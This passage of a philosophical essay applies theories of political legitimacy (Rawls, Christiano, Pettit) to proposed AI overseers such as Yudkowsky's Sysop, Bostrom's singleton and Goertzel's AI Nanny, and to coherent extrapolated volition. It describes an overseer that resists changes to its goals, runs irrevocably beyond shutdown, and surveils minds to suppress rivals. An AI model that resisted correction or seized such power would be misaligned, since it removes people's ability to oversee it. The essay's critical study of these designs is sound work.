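Estlund's requirement draws heavily on Rawls, who held that governments should use political power "only in ways that all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse". Rawls asked for justifications based on public reason, meaning reasons that citizens with different religions and philosophies can share. A government fails this test if it closes shops on Sundays because God commands it, but it might pass if it argued that shop workers need a day off at the same time as their families. Rawls applied the demand mainly to a society's constitution and basic principles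 of justice.

It follows that holding a true but disputed philosophy would not be enough to give someone the right to rule. A ruler whose reasons were too complicated for anyone else to follow would also have trouble claiming that right, even if those reasons would persuade anyone who understood them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a serious difficulty with this approach. With a demanding definition of "reasonable", reasonable people may well agree, but many citizens will dispute the definition. With an undemanding one, nearly everyone counts as reasonable, and they will agree on very little. Rawls hoped to find an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people accept for different reasons, and to set everything else aside. But someone who believes that justice means giving people what they deserve must live under laws that ignore desert. She could fairly say that those laws impose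 other people's view of justice on her as much as laws based on desert would impose hers on them.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus asked for less, requiring people to agree only on rules. Each person may judge a rule by her own principles, perhaps by comparing it with having no rule. A ban on attacking other communities could pass this test. The farmers might accept it because they are pacifists, the city because war is expensive, and the town because it is small. A rule setting how much schooling children must have would be much harder to justify, since some townspeople may prefer no rule.

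Christiano thinks that a society must treat its members as equals, and that conscientious people with ordinary knowledge must be able to see that it does. Suppose an official divides a river's water into fair shares for ten farms, using a calculation that no farmer can check. Each farmer gets what she should, but she has to take the official's word for it, and she knows that officials make mistakes and favour their friends. If the farmers vote on a rule instead, some will think the winning rule unfair, but they can still see that their votes counted as much as anyone's. For Christiano, a member who then takes extra water treats her neighbours as inferiors, because she puts her own judgement above a decision in which all had an equal say. The majority must also treat members as equals, so its authority is limited, and a vote to deprive some of the farmers of their votes would not bind them.

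Richard Arneson and Steven Wall have questioned why visibility should matter so much. If the shares are fair, it is not obvious why a worse division that everyone can inspect would be more just. Christiano answers that because people disagree, make mistakes and favour their own side, they have a fundamental interest in being able to see that their society treats them justly. A perfect official would remove only some of these problems, since the farmers would still disagree, make mistakes and have no way of checking their shares.

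### The case for judging rule by its results

People who judge rule by its results can point to those harmed by decisions made fairly. The child in the farming community will die without penicillin. If all the adults vote with an equal say and keep the ban, they have treated one another as equals, but the child still dies. Suppose that 50 children a year die under such decisions, and that only 5 would die if a competent outsider decided. Defenders of the vote would have to explain to the other 45 families why the adults' equal standing mattered more than their children's lives.

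Arneson adds that voting is a form of power over other people, and that nobody has a basic right to such power. He thinks a person should have it only if that protects people's rights and interests better than the alternatives would. On this view, taking away someone's vote is different from taking away their freedom of religion, because a vote helps decide how others must live. He can still value elections and public reasons highly as safeguards, since they have done a great deal to restrain bad rulers, but on his view people could replace them if they found better safeguards.

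The reply is especially strong when the stakes are high and nobody may reasonably refuse the goal. If authority always required consent, a few selfish people could refuse to give it and enjoy the benefits of a just state without sharing its burdens. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls a theory functionalist if it holds that certain goals, such as escape from violent disorder, are urgent enough to justify a state's authority whether or not its subjects agree.

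A. John Simmons, who thinks legitimate rule requires consent, asks what these theories imply about a state that annexes its neighbour's territory by force and then governs it justly. Most people feel that the annexation is still wrong. Functionalists may answer that people feel this way because real conquerors nearly always mistreat those they conquer, but this gives functionalists no reason to object to a conqueror who was certain to govern justly. Anna Stilz thinks these theories leave out political autonomy. She argues that people need institutions that in some way reflect their own judgements and priorities, or large parts of their lives will seem hostile and beyond their control. However, she thinks a state may override the priorities of people who reject basic justice.

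An outsider could be justified in delivering penicillin over the farmers' objections without gaining any claim to their obedience. The same is true of an army that occupies a country for good reason. Even where a whole population has to cooperate to prevent disorder, one person's disobedience rarely makes any difference, so the importance of the goal does not by itself show that she must comply. Christopher Wellman argues that everyone owes a fair share of the effort because everyone benefits from it. Nozick had already objected to arguments of this kind with the example of neighbours who take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker. He thought a resident who enjoyed the broadcasts without asking for them did not owe the neighbours a day of her time. Wellman's defenders answer that peace is much more important than entertainment. That is true, but this answer limits the argument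 to the few things people cannot do without.

### Pettit and the kindly master

Philip Pettit objects to some kinds of power even if their holders never use them. In *Republicanism* (1997) he imagines a slave whose kindly master lets him live as he pleases. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree even while the master leaves him alone, because the master could interfere at any time, for any reason or none, and nothing would stop him. The slave therefore has good reason to watch the master's moods, flatter him and keep unwelcome opinions to himself, although the master has never threatened him. Berlin and many other liberals thought freedom was the absence of interference, and by that definition the slave is free for as long as the master leaves him alone.

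Pettit therefore defines freedom as non-domination. The master dominates the slave because his power to interfere is arbitrary, meaning that nothing forces him to consider the slave's interests and ideas. A speed limit, by contrast, interferes with drivers but does not dominate them if they can effectively challenge the people who made it. Pettit later called for citizens to have "equally shared control" over those in power. Rost (2026) applies this standard to superintelligence in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*.

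On this view the master cannot solve the problem by becoming kinder or wiser. If he knew exactly what was good for the slave and would never act against it, the slave's freedom to do as he likes would be more secure, but the slave would still have no say in the matter. The slave becomes free when the law takes away the master's power, or when he gains the means to resist it.

Critics reply that Pettit counts harmless power as a wrong. Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant so much stronger and cleverer than his fellow villagers that he could easily rule them. The giant dislikes the idea and goes to live quietly in the hills. The villagers do not flatter him or watch his moods, and they lose no options. Kramer thinks it would be absurd to call them unfree. He and Ian Carter, another critic, hold that freedom depends on how likely interference is. Their view still explains what is wrong with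 most masters, because real slaves can rarely count on kindness. Another objection is that any ten neighbours could together overpower an eleventh, so if the mere ability to do so were enough for domination, everybody would always be dominated.

Pettit has answered that there are wrong ways to make interference less likely. A slave who makes his master less likely to interfere by flattering him every morning is safer, but it would be strange to call him freer. This is a good answer about the slave, but it does not work for the villagers, who never have to please the giant. Pettit can also say that ten neighbours with no common plan are not yet an agent who could dominate anyone, but the giant is already an agent.

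A fair compromise would distinguish being unfree from being wronged. The giant wrongs nobody by being strong, and the villagers have no complaint against him while he stays in the hills, though they might have good reason to want protection in case he changes his mind. The master's position is different because he holds an office, which he can give up whenever he likes. The law recognizes him as the slave's owner and would return the slave to him if the slave ran away.

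An overseer that had the power to rule but left every community alone would be much like the giant. Once it enforced base rules, it would also hold an office, and the communities would have to arrange their lives around its decisions. They might reasonably ask for a way to contest those decisions, even if all of them so far had been good.

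## The first designs for an AI overseer, 2001 to 2012

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) proposed the first design for an AI overseer in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length plan for building an AI that helps people without harming them. He expected that an AI able to rewrite its own program would improve very fast, perhaps reaching superintelligence within weeks or even hours. It would soon develop nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule, and could then do almost anything to the physical world. He thought nobody could prevent an AI from having this potential power, so the open question was how much of it a benevolent AI would use.

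Yudkowsky distinguished physical power from social power. An AI able to rearrange the planet might never give anyone orders, and if it did nothing, people would not know it was there. He argued that human rulers tend to abuse power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and that an AI has no such ancestors. He concluded that if power corrupts only humans, a benevolent AI should acquire as much power as it could, as fast as it could.

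### The Sysop

Yudkowsky thought such an AI would probably become, or build, a "Sysop" (computing slang for a system operator), which would act as the operating system for all the matter in human space. A computer program cannot write to the disk directly and has to send a request to the operating system, which may refuse it. Similarly, people would act on the world through the Sysop, which would do almost anything they asked but would not let them kill, harm or alter anyone without that person's explicit permission. His glossary calls the Sysop "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". Entering someone's living space without consent would be as impossible as breaking the law of conservation of momentum.

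Nozick's central authority has to stop invaders and settle disputes, whereas a Sysop would make most invasions impossible to start. A Sysop would also protect individuals rather than communities. A ban on harming anyone without consent applies between a husband and wife as much as between two cities, so even this short list of base rules would govern how people treat each other at home.

Such a ban needs a definition of consent. Yudkowsky took much of his imagery from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are minds running on computers and nobody may interfere with a citizen without permission. A citizen who goes mad can suffer for thousands of years, too damaged to ask for help. Yudkowsky asks why such citizens did not foresee the madness and authorize help in advance. Advance authorization is sensible for adults, but a child in the religious town could not have given it before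 the town began to shape what she wanted.

Under the scheme, everyone alive at the start could either stay on Earth or "upload", which means transferring their mind to a computer. Each person who uploaded would receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System (the world had about six billion people in 2001). Nobody would have to pay, because an AI with nanotechnology has no use for money.

Equal shares raise a problem about reproduction, since an uploaded mind might copy itself in seconds. If every new person were entitled to an equal share, the fastest copiers would soon reduce everybody to poverty. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the Solar System only once and requiring anyone who creates a person to give that person a minimum amount of matter, energy and computing power. If a share is 1,000 units and the minimum is 10, a man with one share who keeps 10 units to live on can make at most 99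 copies of himself. Each copy has 10 units and cannot make another without earning more. The rule is fair to the man's neighbours, whose shares are untouched, but it also forbids someone who has lost nearly everything to have a child.

People who wanted to keep twentieth-century technology might get the Earth as a refuge. Yudkowsky thought this would be fair if the fraction of humanity that stayed was at least the Earth's fraction of the Solar System's mass. That fraction is about one in 333,000, so about 18,000 people out of six billion would be enough. The Sysop would still watch over the refuge, unobtrusively he hoped, in case somebody tried to seize control of the other inhabitants or built an AI on a home computer to torment it.

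Elsewhere, communities might run "Sysop skins", which are virtual operating systems with their own rules on top of the shared one. This is a very pure form of the two-layer arrangement, but Yudkowsky strongly doubted it would happen because it did not seem strange enough to be a real future. He also thought it anthropomorphic to imagine the Earth as a refuge, which would come about only if people wanted it. His doubt about the skins is reasonable as a forecast, since a world of separate communities with separate laws resembles the present one, but it is not a reason to think such a world would be bad to live in.

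### The argument from a deck of cards

In *Diaspora*, people live in independent societies called polises, with no overseer. Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explains why freedom, immortality and wealth would make all of them peaceful. He did not know whether attack or defence would have the advantage once technology reached its limits, but argued that independent societies would face a terrible problem either way.

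Yudkowsky considers a world in which every new superintelligence founds its own polis and people live in whichever they like. Most of these AIs are good and a few are selfish loners, but eventually one is an aggressor. He compares creating them to turning over cards from a deck until the ace of spades appears. The aggressor absorbs everyone not already protected by another superintelligence, and if attack beats defence, it absorbs the others too.

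If each AI has an independent chance *p* of being an aggressor, the chance that *n* AIs include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent, the chance that there is no aggressor is about 37 percent among 100 AIs and less than one in 20,000 among 1,000. To make 100 AIs as safe as a single AI with a 1 percent risk, their builders would have to cut the risk for each one to about 0.01 percent.

A single overseer could also be bad. If its risk is also 1 percent, the choice is between a 1 percent and a 63 percent chance of disaster. A single overseer is the safer choice at any risk below 63 percent, but this comparison depends on several assumptions.

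It assumes that the AIs fail independently. If all 100 are copies of one design, they may share its flaws, so that either all are safe or all are dangerous. With perfect copies, the chance of disaster is 1 percent whether there is one AI or a hundred. Real systems would probably fall in between, because builders borrow from each other but do not make identical mistakes.

It also assumes that one aggressor can defeat everyone else. Yudkowsky recommended planning for this, since he wanted Friendly AI to be safe even if one bad AI among millions could do severe damage. But perhaps 95 good AIs could hold off a few bad ones. The following table keeps the risk at 1 percent for each of 100 independent AIs and varies how many aggressors must act together to overpower the rest.

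| Aggressors needed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.3% |

If it takes five bad AIs to cause a disaster, the hundred AIs are safer than a single overseer with a 1 percent risk. So the argument depends heavily on whether good AIs could contain a bad one, which was still disputed in the 2020s.

Finally, the comparison counts the overseer as a single card, although it might rule for a very long time. If it has a 0.1 percent chance of going bad in any given year, its chance of lasting a thousand years without doing so is only 37 percent, the same as the chance that the hundred AIs include no aggressor. Yudkowsky could answer that a well-built AI gets safer as it corrects its own errors, which may be true but is a further assumption.

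### The society that nobody can enter

If defence beats attack, peaceful societies are safe from aggressors, but outsiders also can't intervene in cruel ones. The rulers of a polis could create trillions of people in order to torture them, making it what Yudkowsky calls a "hell polis". Under a Sysop, the underlying operating system would prevent anyone from setting one up.

A hell polis is the hardest case for anyone who opposes all interference in communities. Kukathas would let a group treat its members in ways he dislikes as long as they are free to leave, but nobody can leave a hell polis. Nozick's authority would enforce the right to leave, but could not do so through an impregnable wall. The right to leave is therefore worth very little unless someone outside can enforce it.

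However, the overseer itself might be cruel. Suppose there are 100 independent polises of equal size, each with a 1 percent chance of having a cruel ruler. On average, one polis will have a cruel ruler, and 1 percent of people will be victims. A single overseer with a 1 percent chance of being cruel gives the same average, because there is a 1 percent chance that everyone is a victim. The difference is that independent polises will probably contain some victims, while a single overseer will probably have none but could leave nobody free.

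Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome might therefore prefer the hundred polises. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if the overseer is much less likely to be cruel than an ordinary ruler, perhaps because its builders took more care over it. It is also stronger if cruel rulers could create as many victims as they liked, since a single hell polis might then hold more people than the other 99 combined.

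### Bostrom's singleton

Philosophers and AI researchers now often call such a world a singleton, which is a more general term. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its territory, including taxes and the allocation of land. A Sysop would be a singleton, and so would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Even a moral code could be one if everybody followed it and treated other followers better than outsiders, so that everyone was better off joining.

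According to Bostrom, a singleton may contain many kinds of people with incompatible goals, and its inhabitants may choose its policies. A superintelligent one might be almost undetectable in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. He warns against assuming that it would have the usual faults of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity, micromanagement and a tendency to expand their powers.

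The main advantage of a singleton is that it can solve coordination problems. Two states in an arms race may both prefer to stop, but neither can safely stop first. Bostrom also mentions a race to colonize space that would use up resources everybody could have shared, and evolutionary competition that favours traits nobody values. These are reasons to want some singleton, though not necessarily an AI. A self-enforcing moral code might end an arms race among states that need each other's trade, but it would not stop an aggressor that can take whatever it wants.

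The great disadvantage of a singleton is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. A badly run country today may fall behind its rivals, lose people to emigration or be invaded. Other countries' inventions may reach it, and their success may inspire its citizens to revolt. None of this can happen when there are no other countries. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a range of different societies to reduce this danger, which is a further reason for self-governing communities that does not depend on value pluralism. But this would work only if the communities could still influence the singleton. Bostrom notes that surveillance and mind-control technology might let a singleton suppress every internal challenge and last forever.

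### Whether trust is a question of fact

Many people would object that no single entity can be trusted with a Sysop's power. Yudkowsky treats this as a factual claim. If it were true, he says, a benevolent AI would recognize this and set up several independent civilisations instead. He gives the same answer to the claim that it is unsafe to depend on a single system. In his view, the AI's programmers would not decide whether there should be a Sysop, because the answer would follow from basic moral principles and facts that perhaps nobody knows yet.

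This is a good reply to people worried about reliability. Somebody who points to Stalin is predicting how a ruler with unlimited power will behave, and that prediction might be wrong for a mind that evolution did not shape. The reply also commits Yudkowsky to giving up the scheme if the evidence goes against him.

But better evidence of a Sysop's good behaviour would not answer Pettit's objection to the kindly master or Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss, because neither depends on any prediction.

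Yudkowsky's list of factual claims also includes that imposing any one underlying moral rule is morally unacceptable. It is hard to see what observation could confirm or refute this. Perhaps he meant that a wise enough AI could discover whether it is true, since he wanted a Friendly AI to handle any moral question that a human could. In that case, the AI would judge its own right to rule, and people who disagreed with its verdict could not appeal to anyone else.

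He would weigh the frustration of people who hate the idea of a Sysop against the suffering in cruel societies, and he points out that the Sysop could reduce that frustration by being nearly invisible. But an invisible overseer has as much power as a visible one. On Pettit's view, a slave who had never heard of his master would still be unfree, even though he would feel no frustration.

### The city's dangerous experiment

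In Yudkowsky's example of an invisible Sysop, a man may do whatever he likes with the matter he owns, but he gets an error message if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house. This is an easy case because the laser is plainly a weapon. The city's researchers in the three-communities example are a harder case, because they mean no harm and will probably do none.

Suppose that 20,000 people live on the farms and in the religious town, and that the experiment has a one in ten thousand chance of killing them all. The expected number of deaths is two, although the actual number will be either none or 20,000.

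A rule that nobody may endanger others without their consent would stop the experiment. Even if each neighbour were 99.9 percent likely to agree, the chance that all 20,000 would agree would be about two in a billion. The same rule would stop the city from running a chemical plant or flying aeroplanes over the farms.

The overseer could instead allow any experiment with a risk of up to one in ten thousand. But a hundred experiments at that limit have a combined risk of about 1 percent, and a thousand have a combined risk of nearly 10 percent. The city could also divide one dangerous project into many small steps, each within the limit. A limit on the city's total risk each year would work better, because its researchers would have to choose which experiments mattered most.

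Somebody still has to set the limit on risk, and even a perfect estimate of the risk would not show what that limit should be. The communities could settle this by giving each an equal allowance of risk and letting them trade. The farmers might sell most of their allowance for land, since their most dangerous machine is a steam boiler. This respects the communities' choices fairly well, but it is less fair to a farmer who voted against the sale, or to a child whose elders sold the right to endanger her.

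A Sysop could do things that a human government cannot, such as moving the laboratory to a distant moon, or letting the experiment begin and stopping any accident before it spread. The city would lose very little and its neighbours would be safe. The overseer would still have difficulty with experiments whose results it could not predict or contain, such as an attempt to build an AI more capable than itself. That attempt would put the overseer's own position at risk, so the city would have some reason to doubt that the overseer was neutral.

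### Goertzel's choice between growth and stability

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher developing his own system, Novamente, doubted that Yudkowsky's AI would keep its concern for people after rewriting itself many times. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), he sets out two other possibilities, which he calls "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother".

The AI Buddha would improve itself without limit while trying to maximize happiness, growth and choice. Growth here means an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Goertzel included it because an AI that cared only about happiness might turn the universe into an endless, unchanging wave of pleasure. He included choice because happiness and growth alone would permit an AI to kill unhappy people painlessly and replace them with better minds. He hoped these abstract principles would survive the AI's changes to itself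 better than a specific rule against killing humans would, though he admitted nobody could test this yet.

This scheme limited the right to choose. When two beings wanted incompatible things, the AI would support the one whose choice would lead to more happiness and growth overall. If a far more advanced mind wanted the matter in the farmers' valley, the AI would consider the farmers' wishes but might decide against them. Under Yudkowsky's system of shares, the farmers would own the valley and could refuse. Goertzel conceded that he could not guarantee that people could go on living on Earth as they do now.

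Goertzel's AI Big Brother, which he also calls a "Singularity Steward", would be only somewhat smarter than humans and would try to keep itself and humanity much as they are. It would prevent anyone from developing technology that could destroy humanity. Goertzel imagined that life under it could be close to a utopia, with cheap food and power, effective medical care and small city-states where like-minded people lived however they chose. The AI could value free will at least as much as happiness, and restrict people only when their actions threatened human survival.

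Goertzel acknowledged that enforcing these few base rules might be very intrusive. The Steward would analyse huge amounts of surveillance data to find out who was plotting against the established order. It might scan brains all over the world for murderous thoughts and for ideas about building a rival AI, and in extreme cases it might alter the brains of rebellious researchers. Because an invention begins as a thought, a short list of rules meant to prevent every dangerous invention could require more intrusion than a long code of ordinary laws.

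Goertzel suggested that the Steward could depend on humans for its survival. This might give people some leverage, since they could threaten to stop maintaining its machines, but a Steward that read their minds would know of any such plan in advance. He also thought the builder of a Steward would most likely be a particular power bloc pursuing its own interests. He thought a good Steward would require either that the world's political systems become more rational and ethical or that a small group with good intentions build one first.

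He tentatively preferred the AI Buddha, although he considered it riskier. He planned to study less advanced AI quickly, explain the results to the public, and then choose. If self-improving AI looked too dangerous, people should build the Steward and proceed slowly, moving towards greater intelligence only if the Steward and the vast majority of humans agreed. He hoped a broad group of people would choose the principles and opposed leaving the choice to one person or a tiny research team.

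### A temporary AI nanny

By 2011, Goertzel had reluctantly accepted a version of the Steward that would eventually leave. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that it lets people do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that human institutions cannot monitor it. He also did not want a permanent ban on new technology. He thought an AI that merely protected people would be much easier to build than one that could be relied on to transform the world for the better. He considered Yudkowsky's ideas too speculative, including coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

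The nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a large force of robots. Its goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing technologies that threatened its work. It would strongly resist changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, and would avoid anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its instructions. It would have to give up control of the world within 200 years.

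A fixed term reduces the danger that a good overseer will go bad. If the risk were 0.1 percent each year, the total risk would be about 18 percent over 200 years, compared with 63 percent over a thousand. But the nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI, so it would have to let people develop its successor while stopping them from developing a rival. The two might look very similar during development.

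The nanny's term might also be longer than promised. Goertzel chose 200 years somewhat arbitrarily and suggested restarting the nanny if people had not solved the hard problems by then. His academic article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) includes the possibility of a nanny that holds back superintelligence forever.

The 2011 list does not mention self-governing communities, and its rule about majorities would give them little protection. A few thousand farmers cannot form a majority of humankind, and most people might not care what happened to them. The nanny's goal of ending disease would also give it a reason to override the farmers' ban on penicillin.

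Goertzel answers several objections. Like Yudkowsky, he says that power corrupts because of human psychology, so it may not corrupt an AI. He also addresses the worry that the developers might secretly program the nanny to obey them. He replies that they have a reason not to, because other people might torture them to get the password, and that an open and democratic project would make such cheating less likely. He agrees that the nanny is odious, but says that government is also odious and apparently necessary.

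If somebody noticed a fatal flaw soon after the AI nanny took over, it would be too late to fix it, and Goertzel's entire answer is "Oops." People couldn't correct a bad nanny because it would have the same resistance to changing its goals that stops a good one from becoming a tyrant. Its instructions require it to listen to their complaints, and it might, but Goertzel admits it could misinterpret that instruction too.

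According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a Friendly AI. Goertzel was probably right that an AI that never rewrites itself avoids one of the hardest problems, which is keeping its goals intact as it becomes more intelligent. But the builders would still have to make the nanny understand what counts as an involuntary death, or what most people would oppose if they knew the facts. They would have to solve these problems before switching it on, even though the reason for building it was to gain time to solve them.

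## Choosing the overseer's values: extrapolated volition and its rivals from 2004

Enforcing even a very short list of base rules requires the overseer to take sides in moral disputes. Every community might accept a ban on cruelty, but to enforce it the overseer has to decide who can suffer. The farmers in the three-communities example slaughter pigs, and the city may run artificial minds on its computers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss how people might judge whether an AI has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake. A resident who torments one of the city's artificial minds is a torturer if it can suffer, but is only playing a game if it can't. The overseer cannot wait for everyone to agree, because the farmers and the resident will carry on in the meantime.

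An exit right requires deciding when a child is old enough to choose. Suppose an eleven-year-old girl in the religious town asks to move to the city. If she is old enough to decide, her parents are imprisoning her by keeping her at home, but if she is not, the city would be abducting her by taking her in. The town may lose many of its children if the age limit is low, and a high limit gives it more years to shape what they want.

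Such rules might still pass Rawls's test of public reason, since people can accept a rule for shared reasons even if it suits some of them better than others. But somebody has to choose the rules, and since 2004 several writers have looked for ways to choose them without simply building in the programmers' opinions.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) makes the best-known proposal. It starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In its example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

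Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to predict what humankind would want if people were better informed and wiser, and to act where those wishes agree. It would model the minds of the people now alive and alter the models in four ways. It would give the modelled people more knowledge, give them more time and ability to think, and make them more like the people they wish they were. It would also let them grow up together for longer, arguing and influencing one another, because people do not form their values alone. The third change would affect Fred, for example, who wants to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A Fred who had outgrown his hatred would be horrified by the murder, so the AI would leave it out of his volition.

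Some of these predictions would be much less certain than others. Yudkowsky calls a wish "spread" if nobody can predict it and "muddled" if it contradicts itself, like wanting a banana only until you get one. He also measures a wish's distance from the present person. Fred would accept the news about the diamond at once, but he might need years of education to accept another wish of his wiser self, and he might never understand a third.

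A wish is coherent if the AI predicts that many people would strongly share it and few would strongly oppose it. Unlike in a majority vote, the strength and clarity of wishes count as well as their number, so a strong, settled preference of 10 percent of humanity can outweigh a mild, muddled preference of 60 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our very distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, the AI should not fill everyone's life with it, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecake that already exists.

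Where the predictions diverge, the AI would leave people's options open and wait for them to decide.

Yudkowsky treated all of this as provisional. While writing the essay, he decided that even the rules for weighing wishes might have to change, since a procedure that always requires compromise is hard to replace with a better one. He called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) an "initial dynamic", meant to find out what procedure people would want instead. It might hand over to a constitution or a legislature, or shut itself down. He guessed that people would want a few background rules that anyone could learn, more like laws of nature than legislation. This resembles the two-layer arrangement, but he refused to write it into the AI because it was only his guess.

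### The Last Judge and the off switch

If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the young AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would review the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could refuse to start the AI or switch it off, but they could not keep adjusting it until they liked the result. He would allow them about three attempts, because each extra attempt gives them more power over the outcome. Choosing among three designs gives them 1.6 bits of influence over the future, compared with four bits for sixteen designs.

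The Last Judge would have a very hard job. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to someone from 1800, when interracial marriage would have shocked even most abolitionists. A judge who rejected every future that shocked him would have prevented much moral progress, but one who had learned to distrust his shock might approve something monstrous.

These safeguards mostly apply before the AI takes charge. Yudkowsky thought that at some point it must begin to run irrevocably, with no special role for the programmers. People would then depend on the AI to predict what they would regret and change course, and they could not shut it off if it predicted badly.

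### A rule the communities share and one they do not

Suppose the city has 80,000 people, the farms 12,000 and the town 8,000. Yudkowsky gives no formula for coherence, but a crude one multiplies the number of people who hold a wish by its strength on a scale from 1 to 10.

The first proposed rule would let the overseer give medicine to any child who would otherwise die. The city and the town favour it with a strength of 1, since their own children already have medicine. The farmers oppose it with a strength of 9. The second rule would let any child leave home at twelve. The city favours it with a strength of 1, the farmers oppose it with a strength of 1, and the town opposes it with a strength of 9.

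The AI then extrapolates and finds that 10,000 of the farmers oppose the medicine only because they think one modern drug would bring in all the others and end their way of life. If they are mistaken and knew it, they would want their children saved as strongly as they now oppose the drug. The other 2,000 would keep the ban whatever the facts were. More knowledge doesn't change views on the second rule, because the townspeople already know what twelve-year-olds are like and think that passing on the faith matters more than an early choice.

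| Rule | For, now | Against, now | For, extrapolated | Against, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine for a dying child | 88,000 | 108,000 | 178,000 | 18,000 |
| Leaving home at twelve | 80,000 | 84,000 | 80,000 | 84,000 |

The medicine rule becomes a base rule, and each community sets its own age for leaving. This division does not treat everyone alike. A twelve-year-old in the town who wants to leave must stay, because her elders already control her life and the overseer has left that control in place.

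The scores also require the AI to compare how strongly different people want things, and nobody knows how to do this precisely. If the AI rated the city's wish at 2 instead of 1, support for the second rule would double to 160,000 and the town might lose.

### Whether idealised wishes would agree

Many critics doubt that wiser people would agree. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that CEV treats all moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little thought or impulses that people's best selves would reject. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) also see no strong reason to expect convergence, since even equally intelligent people can differ in their ethics because they started from different childhood assumptions and had different experiences, in a different order.

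Yudkowsky hoped that humanity's wishes would cohere. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, he argued, but these hatreds point in opposite directions and cancel out, whereas the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. He accepted that he might be wrong, in which case the AI should conclude that humankind does not want anything in the relevant sense, and stop. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) notes that people already live with divergent preferences without conflict, and that CEV would neither require nor produce complete agreement. *Positive Alignment* (2026) drops the assumption of a single coherent endpoint and aims instead to support many people and organisations with different goals.

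These replies work well for an overseer with only a few base rules, because communities that disagree about nearly everything else may all want protection from attack. They help less with the rules about which beings can suffer and when a child may choose, because agreement on those is least likely and the overseer has to act even without it.

Yudkowsky would let the AI try a few reasonable definitions of what people want if the first gave no coherent answer. Limiting the number reduces the risk of searching until agreement appears by chance. If each definition had an independent 5 percent chance of showing agreement where none exists, three definitions would produce at least one false result 14 percent of the time, and a hundred would more than 99 percent of the time.

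### Who is included and how the idealising works

Yudkowsky would include everyone alive when the AI starts. He defends this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda terrorists who are building a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. Neither he nor the terrorists would follow advice to adopt the other's values. Each side might still accept advice to distrust its present opinions and consult everyone, because this is the best either could hope for from the other.

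The argument works for people who might have built the AI, but it gives much less protection to anyone who could not have. Yudkowsky would let humanity decide later whether to include chimpanzees, who would have no say. Infants are also a difficulty because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the infant's mind might turn it into something very strange. This is partly why he preferred one volition for all humankind to a separate one for each person.

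Giving each self-governing community its own extrapolated volition would face Yudkowsky's main objection to individual volitions. People who share a collective procedure can vote to split it up, but afterwards they have no shared procedure for reuniting. The programmers would have to get the boundaries and the rules between communities exactly right at the first attempt. They would also have to decide which community's volition includes a woman who lives in the religious town and wants to leave.

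The method of idealising also affects the result. According to the encyclopedia article *Coherent extrapolated volition*, Bostrom observes that the proposal has several "free parameters", and different settings yield different versions. An AI that models this woman with more knowledge and plenty of time alone might predict that she would leave the town, while one that models her growing up further with her family and neighbours might predict that she would stay and try to change it. Both versions fit Yudkowsky's description. He accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard, and did not mind as long as people ended up somewhere good to live.

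A worse possibility is that most people's idealised selves would be selfish. Yudkowsky considered a world in which only 20 percent care about being good. The other 80 percent might let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule would require no sacrifice from the voters. He admitted that CEV does not exclude this, but he refused to add a bill of rights, because any right he chose would give him power over everyone who disagreed with it, and he thought he would get at least three rights wrong in a list of ten. If each right had an independent 70 percent chance of being correct, all ten would be correct only about 3 percent of the time.

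*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues for a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even idealised wishes could not override. People need these things for almost any goal. If CEV found that wiser people would endorse some kindly deception, an AI following CEV alone would deceive them, but the floor would forbid this. The floor protects well against a lying overseer. However, an honest, competent and predictable overseer could still let the 80 percent have their torture chambers, so a moral judgement about cruelty would still be needed.

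### Consent that people would give

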